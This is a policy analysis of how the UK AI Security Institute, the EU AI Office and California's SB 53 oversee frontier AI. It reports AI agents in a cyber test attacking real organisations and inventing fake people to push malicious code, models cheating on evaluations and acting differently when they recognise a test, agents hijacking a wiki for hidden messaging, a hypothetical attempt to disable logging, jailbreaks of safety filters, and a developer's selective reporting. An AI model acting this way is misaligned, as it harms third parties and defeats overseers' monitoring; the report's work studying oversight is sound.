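In June 2023 the department employed one AI researcher. AISI (2024) reported that less than a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers and had recruited some of its leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, more than eight times what Congress allowed the American centre for 2026.

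Pay partly explains how the institute has recruited technical staff. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered them between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. At the top of the range, more than half was a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Leading AI companies pay much more, but the institute can offer researchers work on unreleased models from several rival companies. The FDIC struggled to recruit bank examiners in New York and had nothing similar to offer them.

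The institute also has an easier workload than most regulators. EPA must make a finding on every new chemical companies submit, whereas the institute chooses what to test and has concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It therefore has no queue of unread filings, and it needs few of the lawyers and case officers who take up much of an ordinary regulator's budget. If Parliament required it to assess every frontier model by a deadline and defend its decisions in court, 100 researchers might not be enough.

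### How a test works

The institute needs an agreement with the developer to test an unreleased model. It has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. It announced a wider partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a new one with Microsoft in May 2026. It needs no permission to test models whose weights anyone can download. In 2026 its staff found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

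The institute's tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, models' ability to act on their own, and effects on society. Testers switch off the developer's filters to measure what a model could do for a skilled attacker, and try to get past the filters to measure how well they work.

Work on filters can continue for months. In May 2025 the institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, first in ChatGPT Agent and later in GPT-5. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes roughly weekly meetings and special versions OpenAI set up so the testers could probe particular weaknesses. A developer working this way can fix a flaw and have the testers attack the fix soon afterwards. Exchanging written filings and official replies would take much longer.

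Tests of a finished model before release are more rushed. No British law sets a minimum testing period, so the time available depends largely on the company's launch date.

The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, published in spring 2026, covered both the model's abilities and its filters. Staff tested its abilities on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into over many steps. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks. It failed on another range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had yet completed. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it got stuck on the office network and never reached the industrial equipment. The ranges had no human defenders, so success on one did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected company.

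In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that got past the filters. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets a model to comply with many different forbidden requests, and this one worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked. A regulator with the FDA's powers could have delayed the release until its staff had repeated the test.

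The institute also has to keep building harder tests. In *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, Kovacs (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the most difficult cyber range the institute had built. Once the best models all complete a range, officials can no longer use it to tell which is more dangerous.

Developers learn more from the tests than the public does. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that testers had made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and recorded more than 62,000 harmful results. Every model was vulnerable, but the institute did not name them, so a customer could not tell which was worst. By then the institute had published only two detailed evaluations. It has since published more about named models, including GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Mythos models.

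### What testers find and what only developers know

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested whether the model would attack targets outside the limits of a cyber test. Testers used Petri, a tool in which other AI models simulate the whole environment, so no real system was at risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target gets from someone else. OpenAI's own figures would not have led officials to expect this finding.

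OpenAI's launch announcement gave a different impression. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the company said Sol had gone beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. The announcement left out the less favourable outside results, although OpenAI described them in the longer technical document released with the model. The 0 percent and the institute's finding can both be accurate, because they came from different tests. But an official who received only OpenAI's figure would have thought the problem was solved.

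*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that testing can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better technique or more time. This matters in practice, since the institute's staff found that agents completed harder tasks when allowed to use more computing power.

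Outside testers cannot discover some other facts, however skilled they are. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The company missed some records, and in August it found a fourth case, dating from January, while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The British testers could have questioned the same model for months without learning of the January break-in. A duty to report incidents would not have revealed it promptly either, because Anthropic did not know about it for seven months.

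Developers also see how a model behaves when their own staff use it for long periods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while employees were using the model under monitoring. A short government test would probably have missed it too. The AI Security Institute has some insight into internal use because it tests the systems that developers use to monitor their internal models, but it depends on the companies to tell it what those systems have detected.

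### The attack on a software project in July 2026

The institute's most serious failure happened in late July 2026, while staff were testing a new cyber range against an older one. They ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' filters off, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test.

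| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

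The other five models did not misbehave in any of their 44 runs, but this is weak evidence that they are safer than Sol. Sol misbehaved in 1 of 35 runs. If the other models misbehaved at the same rate, the chance of no incidents would be (34/35)⁴⁴, or about 28 percent.

The institute's own mistakes contributed. In some runs, the instructions wrongly told the agent that the intended route was off limits. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that this made it very hard, perhaps impossible, to succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. Staff had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. They also had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on July 25. The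 security team noticed it on July 28, only because its general network monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and then contained it within about an hour.

Some of AISI's own research had pointed to the danger. In April it described an agent in an isolated test environment that had worked out which organisation was running the test. On July 21 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less alarming than deceiving a stranger, which AISI says it had never seen a model do before. Still, the people running this test relied on the models to respect its limits, even though AISI's researchers knew that models ignored such limits.

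Anthropic and the institute each investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way and published their results on October 23. Anthropic replayed the worst run many times without a real internet connection, and Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the results. The model began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from an early point, and in 13 percent when researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when an edit made clear that the developers were real. Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays.

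The institute's researchers were less reassured. In their own simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, giving invalid reasons. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They also found that newer Anthropic models more often remarked that they were being tested, so the lower attack rate might mean that the models behaved better or only that they recognised the test.

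If Anthropic had filed its replay results with a regulator that had no testers, officials would have seen a clear improvement from one model to the next and had little basis for questioning it. The institute's experiments provided a specific reason to doubt the improvement, but the institute could not resolve that doubt alone. Its researchers suspected that the model was reasoning towards a conclusion that suited its task. To confirm this, they said, they would need further experiments and information about the model's training, which they did not have.

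After the incident, the institute suspended its riskiest cyber tests for about two months while several of its teams and the National Cyber Security Centre rebuilt the controls. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. Staff also searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Developers kept releasing models in the meantime, which is one reason the simulated test of GPT-6 Astra was useful. To test frontier models safely, a government needs security engineers as well as AI researchers, and a way to keep testing when something goes wrong.

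### Does the lack of powers help?

Supporters of the British approach argue that developers cooperate because the institute cannot punish them. A company takes a risk by handing over an unreleased model with the filters off. If the same office could fine the company or block the launch, its lawyers might advise it to provide only what the law required. The institute's access is consistent with this argument, and both OpenAI and Anthropic kept cooperating after the July incident. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

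Federal Reserve examiners can penalize banks, yet they see more of a bank's internal records than the institute sees of a developer's. A company may be less frank with an examiner than with a friendly researcher, but it cannot refuse the examiner access to its records. Voluntary cooperation is also less likely than compulsion to produce unwelcome information, such as training records that might explain why a model deceives people.

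A developer can also narrow its consent without withdrawing it. After the July incident and a separate one at a private testing company, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. That is a sensible precaution, but it means the company will decide how dangerous a version of its model the government may examine. The institute could object, but it would have to accept whatever OpenAI offered.

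Because the institute depends on good relations with its partners, it might also be reluctant to criticise them. Its published work gives some evidence against this. The Astra findings were awkward for OpenAI, and the institute disclosed its own failure within a week of discovering it. But outsiders see only what the institute chooses to publish, so they cannot know whether it has ever softened or withheld a result to protect its access.

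Ministers could keep the testers separate from enforcement while giving another body the power to require access to models and records. The EU has given its AI Office legal powers to evaluate models. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but in late 2026 the institute was still testing by agreement with developers. In October 2026 the institute set out the technical practices it thought developers most urgently needed, and said it would work with industry to develop them.

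## Model reports to the European AI Office

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act of 2024. Unlike the British institute, it has the legal power to demand a developer's documents, insist on access to a model, and have the model withdrawn from the market. Most of the leading developers have also promised to send it detailed confidential filings about their most advanced models. Developers' duties under the Act began on August 2, 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

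### What developers file

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold and about half the estimated total for GPT-4. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

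Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article does not define a good evaluation or specify what a report should contain, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these four duties into three kinds of filing.

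| Filing | What it covers | When the Office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | How the company tests its models, what risks it will accept, and who is responsible | Within five business days of the company adopting it |
| Model report | One model's risks, tests and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends its main reasons first |
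| Serious incident report | What happened, the likely cause, and the company's response | Within 2 to 15 days of the company learning of the incident, depending on the harm |

A model report, formally called a Safety and Security Model Report, describes what the model can do and how the company intends it to behave. The company explains in it why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it has left, and what would make that reasoning fail. The report also includes the results of the company's tests, the limits of its safeguards, and any reports by outside evaluators. The company may black out passages only if a national security law requires it to. It must update the report if its reasoning no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

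This is much more than the summaries California receives, and it includes a little of the underlying data. For each evaluation, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers asked and how the model replied. Five examples can easily miss grading errors. In the invented water plant test, the company's graders wrongly marked 40 of 1,000 replies as harmless, and a random sample of five would have only about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.96⁵) of including one of them. The Office can ask for more examples, but its staff must first suspect that they need them.

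Signing the Code is voluntary, although the duties in the Act are not. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. A company that stays out must show in some other way that it complies. The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information, as Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

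The Code leaves the most important decision to developers, who define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office therefore has to enforce the Code against definitions it has little power over. Each company chooses what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and doesn't have to disclose that these are choices. The paper proposes a public list of such choices that every developer would have to fill in, while remaining free to choose as it likes. This would make companies' reports easier to compare, but it would not tell officials how much risk is too much.

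The timing also favours developers. EPA receives notice of a new chemical at least 90 days before production starts, whereas a model report can reach the AI Office on the day customers start using the model. The Act has no approval stage, so the developer does not have to wait for anyone to read the report. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers the July break-in at Hugging Face.

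### Who may read the filings

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It protects trade secrets, source code, and information whose disclosure could damage an investigation or national security. Officials may request only the information they strictly need, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The deletion rule limits the damage a thief could do. But investigators may need old filings as evidence, and to keep them, the Office would have to interpret "need" generously.

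Within the EU, the Office can share more information than EPA could under the original chemicals law. If a national regulator can't finish investigating a high-risk AI product because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the Office for help. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, who have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Act gives them no general right to read model reports, but the panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs from a developer. The Office can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

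Sharing reports with other governments is harder. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which it has an agreement guaranteeing adequate secrecy. This clause may not cover the British institute and the American testing centre, the two bodies that know most about testing frontier models, because neither is a regulator. The Office could still ask a developer for permission to show them a report.

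The public sees much less. Companies that signed the Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce a risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. Anyone can request documents from the Commission under a separate EU law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation.

### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

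Article 91 lets the Commission, acting through the Office, require a developer to supply the documents it has to keep under the Act and any other information the Office needs to check compliance. FTC lawyers can also compel documents, but they are looking for breaches of consumer law, whereas the AI Office can ask directly about safety.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office can also order an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel sends it a formal warning, called a qualified alert. The developer must provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code.

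Under Article 93, the Office can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it, or recall it. But it can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The burden of proof is therefore on the regulator, as it was for the FDA once Vioxx was on sale, and the Office cannot use this power unless it can run a convincing evaluation. Before it issues an order, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

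Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) points out that the same limits apply to a company that refuses access to a model or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request. A company therefore risks much more by misleading the Office in reply to a formal request than by leaving something out of a voluntary briefing, so a formal request is worth sending even when the Office expects to learn little from it. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

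The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left these duties and powers in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. It also extended the Office's supervision to AI products made by the same company as the underlying model and to AI systems built into very large online platforms. Models that went on the market before August 2025 have a separate grace period until August 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

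### Staff, pay and outside experts

The AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 and the regulation and compliance team 34. Most of the others worked on tasks such as promoting AI research and the use of AI in Europe. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that had urged the Commission to use its new powers early, said only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

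The European Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027. Its recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), advertises about 40 enforcement jobs for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, all dependent on the 2027 budget. Recruits get a one-year contract that the Commission can extend to at most six years in total, so the Office will keep losing people just as they become most useful. Recruits must also be EU citizens and speak two EU languages, which rules out most of the people now testing models in London and San Francisco.

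Pay is another obstacle. A software developer on the same contract grade at Europol, the EU's police agency in The Hague, earns between €4,449 and €5,034 a month, according to the job listing *Senior Agent* (2026). That is about €53,000 to €60,000 a year, less than the bottom of the British institute's range for technical staff. Allowances and an exemption from national income tax narrow the gap but are unlikely to close it for someone a frontier developer also wants to hire.

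The Office can make up for some of this with outside help. In 2025 the Commission advertised contracts worth about €9 million for specialists to help assess dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It appointed the scientific panel in June 2026 for a two-year term, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Unlike the Office's contract staff, panel members can come from outside the EU. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, who helped write the work on frontier auditing. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist and panel member, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

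The panel's members are experts whom the Office could not afford to employ full-time. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on recent incidents in which developers lost control of models. But most members have academic jobs, and others work for research organisations, so they cannot read every model report or spend weeks trying to break a new safeguard. They can tell the Office which parts of a report to distrust, but someone else usually has to check those parts.

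### The first four months of enforcement

For the first year, when the Office had no formal powers, it held what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, who sent it information and discussed how to improve their methods. The European Commission describes these talks as its preferred starting point and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The Commission has not published how many model reports it received or what its staff thought of them.

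The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. KIberblick reports that most of these companies were not yet talking to the Office informally. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

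OpenAI and Anthropic were talking to the European AI Office, and both had voluntarily given it documents after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Office decided that the documents were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the Office was asking about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. This is good evidence that somebody in the Office reads what developers send and can tell when something is missing. In DuPont's case, EPA accepted an incomplete answer because nobody there knew what to look for.

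Incident reports have worked less well. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers had found the agents' posts, about 18,000 over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed the filing but would not say when it was made. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on September 18, says that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki takeover. Because the filings are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a report exists.

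Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed nothing about a third case, which independent researchers made public on September 11. The researchers said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest. The Act requires a report of any "serious incident" but does not make clear how serious an incident has to be, and OpenAI may have read the term narrowly. By the time enforcement began in August, the Office had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best chance of learning of incidents that companies choose not to report. Even when a company files a report, EU rules do not require an independent investigation, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out.

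The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September and began testing both, KIberblick reports. It is unclear whether ENISA got access under Article 92 or by agreement. When journalists asked about OpenAI's agents the next day, Regnier said the Commission could "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

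Four months is too short to read much into that. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, but none of the early cases under it led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience with competition law. The AI Office must also consider retaliation by Washington. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports.

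### Can 72 people use these powers?

The EU has a more complete set of legal tools for frontier AI than any other government. The AI Office can require developers to file reports, penalize misleading ones, test the models they describe and remove those models from a market of about 450 million people. Even with unlimited staff, developers could still release a model before anyone had read its report, and the Office would still have no agreed standard for how much risk is too much. Within those limits, the main uncertainty is whether the 72 people in the Office's safety and compliance teams can do the work.

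The Office's safety team can probably read the reports it receives. If the seven developers named above as signatories each released four covered models a year and updated each report once, the Office would receive 56 reports a year, or about 1.5 per person on the team. That is a lighter workload than EPA's reviewers have. Following Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models would reduce it further.

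Checking the reports takes far more people. The British institute, with over 100 technical staff, spent months on a single company's safeguards against biological misuse. The AI Office's safety team is less than half that size and must also prepare cases that could hold up in court. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the Commission fills every post it has proposed for 2027, the two teams will have about 110 staff.

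Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would work much like the examiners the Federal Reserve assigns to a large bank. They might notice things that never appear in a model report, such as how a model behaves during months of internal use. But placing three people at each of the seven developers would take 21 of the safety team's 38 members.

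## California's quarterly risk summaries

California also collects confidential safety filings, but its officials receive less information than the European AI Office and can do much less with it. Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires.

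### What developers send

The law requires developers to publish more about the models they release than about their internal use of models. When a developer with revenue above $500 million releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the systems meant to control it. The company's assessments of internal use stay private, but it sends the emergency office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and communicates in writing.

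The California Legislature did not specify what a summary should contain or what an assessment should examine. A company must follow its own framework, including any assessments it promised there, so a company that promised little will have little to summarise.

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model 10,000 coding tasks in one quarter. Monitoring software flags 40 of them. Staff decide that 38 were harmless and that in the other two the model tried to switch off the company's logging. The developer might write that its monitoring detected a small number of anomalies and that overall risk remained low. An official who read this would not know what the model had tried to do, how many incidents the software had missed, or how carefully staff had examined the 38.

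The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the developer a reason to mention the two attempts. However, it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the developer could argue that "low" was an honest judgement.

Three months is also a long time in AI development. Anthropic noticed the most worrying behaviour of its Mythos Preview model only after employees had begun using it widely, and officials who relied on the summaries might have heard about such behaviour months later. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but state officials said that even the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The summaries may therefore be the state's only regular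 way to learn about less serious problems inside these companies.

### How the assessments became confidential

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made the internal assessments public. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter 2024 bill by the same sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. The next month Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow their recommendations. He presented it as a public disclosure law in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025).

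By September the bill was considerably weaker. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes legislators had made since the committee first approved the bill and attributes them to opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, two industry groups opposed it, and three others, including the California Chamber of Commerce, wanted further amendments.

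| | Earlier draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the emergency office |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the strictest duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | No |

Trade secrets and security are good reasons to keep some of this material from the public, but legislators could have protected both with the milder rule they wrote for published documents. When a developer publishes its framework or a report on a released model, it may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Instead of applying the same rule to assessments of internal use, legislators made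 the whole summary secret and dropped the audits that might have made up for the lack of public scrutiny.

The latest amendments went into print less than a week before the committee's hearing on September 11. The committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The state administration later said that, because of late amendments, legislators had considered the bill's cost without including the emergency office's costs.

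### What officials may do with a summary

Developers submit the summaries through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as part of the state's cybersecurity centre. The public can use the same portal to report incidents. The law gives officials clear instructions about incident reports but much less guidance about the summaries.

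| | Critical safety incident report from a developer | Summary of risks from internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Must the emergency office review it? | Yes | No such duty |
| Who in the office may read it? | No special limit, unless it concerns internal use | Only staff with "a specific need to know" |
| May officials send it to the Legislature, the governor, federal agencies or other state agencies? | Yes | Not on the list of documents they may send |
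| Does the office's annual report cover it? | Yes, in anonymous and combined form from January 2027 | No |
| Can the public request it? | No | No |

The law does not expressly forbid officials from sharing a summary. A lawyer for the emergency office could argue that an expert in another department has a specific need to know what it contains. But the law lists incident reports and whistleblower reports as documents officials may share, and a cautious official would probably conclude that legislators left out the summaries on purpose.

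This could keep the summaries from the officials best placed to use them. Only the attorney general can sue a developer for violating SB 53, and he has no clear right to see what the developer sent to the emergency office. The law protects safety employees who report dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to certain people within their own company. An employee who knew that a summary was misleading might therefore go to the attorney general, who may never have seen the summary. The attorney general could forward the employee's report to the emergency office, which could compare it with the summary, but the law does not clearly allow the office to send him the summary.

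SB 53 also does not let the emergency office demand the full assessment behind a summary. The office can ask for it, and a company that wants a good relationship with the state may agree. The attorney general could subpoena the assessment under a separate state law when investigating a possible violation. But the best grounds for suspecting a violation might be in the summary or the assessment itself.

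Even if officials had the full assessment and found it alarming, SB 53 would not let them order the company to fix a safeguard or stop using the model, so they would have to persuade the company to act.

The exemption from the public records law covers every summary automatically and has no end date, so developers do not have to justify the secrecy as chemical companies now must at EPA. The emergency office does not have to publish how many summaries it has received.

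### Penalties

A large developer that fails to send a summary, makes a misleading statement or does not follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, far below the EU's 3 percent. The penalty is probably enough to make companies file on time, since a summary takes little work to write and a missing one is easy to prove. It is a weaker deterrent against dishonesty when an honest summary might raise awkward questions about a valuable research project. A lawsuit would also damage a company's reputation, which might worry its managers more than the fine, but the attorney general would first have to discover the problem.

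### Two positions at the emergency office

In March 2026, the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) listed the governor's proposed spending on SB 53. The emergency office would get two positions and $618,000 a year to set up and run the reporting system. This was slightly less than the three positions and $668,000 a year the office requested to help cities and counties include household pets in their evacuation plans. The Department of Justice, which the attorney general leads, would get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year for SB 53.

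The comparison with pets shows how small a task the administration thought the AI filings would be. It is a little unfair, because California has hundreds of cities and counties that need help with their plans, while only a few companies develop frontier models. But the emergency office had 1,914 positions in the proposed budget, and the new law accounted for only about one in a thousand of them. The proposal covered ways for developers to submit reports and summaries, and did not mention testing models or checking what companies wrote.

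Legislators approved both amounts without changes, according to the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026). The money became available in July 2026, six months after the law took effect. Anyone who read the first summaries before then presumably had other duties as well.

Two employees can read these filings. If the law covers eight developers and each files four times a year, the office will receive 32 summaries a year, or 16 per employee, about one every three weeks. With 15 developers, the most that the federal Bureau of Industry and Security expected its proposed rule to cover, each employee would receive 30 a year, or one every 12 days. A backlog like EPA's, of more than 3,000 risk notices, could not easily build up here.

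Suppose checking a summary meant reading the full assessment behind it, examining a sample of the company's logs and interviewing its staff, and that this took one person six weeks. Checking 32 summaries a year would then take 192 weeks of work. Two employees who each work 46 weeks a year have 92 weeks between them, so they could check fewer than half, even if they ignored incident reports and the annual report to the Legislature. They would also need computers and access to models to repeat any of the company's tests.

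At present, though, hiring ten more people would not help much unless legislators also let them demand information, because they would have no legal right to see the assessments or logs. California's emergency office has a light workload but lacks the powers that would make careful reading worthwhile. EPA's reviewers, by contrast, had strong powers after 2016 but too little time to use them.

A team of two is also vulnerable to turnover. EPA published almost no risk notices for three years after one employee retired, and a resignation at the emergency office could remove half the people assigned to SB 53.

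The office has since gained some expertise. In June 2026 Michael Chen became its AI science adviser through a residency programme run by the California Council on Science and Technology, according to Friedrich's *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Chen had worked at METR, the nonprofit evaluator, where he helped review a developer's report on the risk of sabotage by AI agents. He now advises senior officials on incidents and on the dangers of internal use, including sabotage and the automation of AI research. This experience makes him unusually well qualified to notice what a summary leaves out. A second adviser, Justin Norman, joined the Department of Technology, which recommends changes to the law's definitions.

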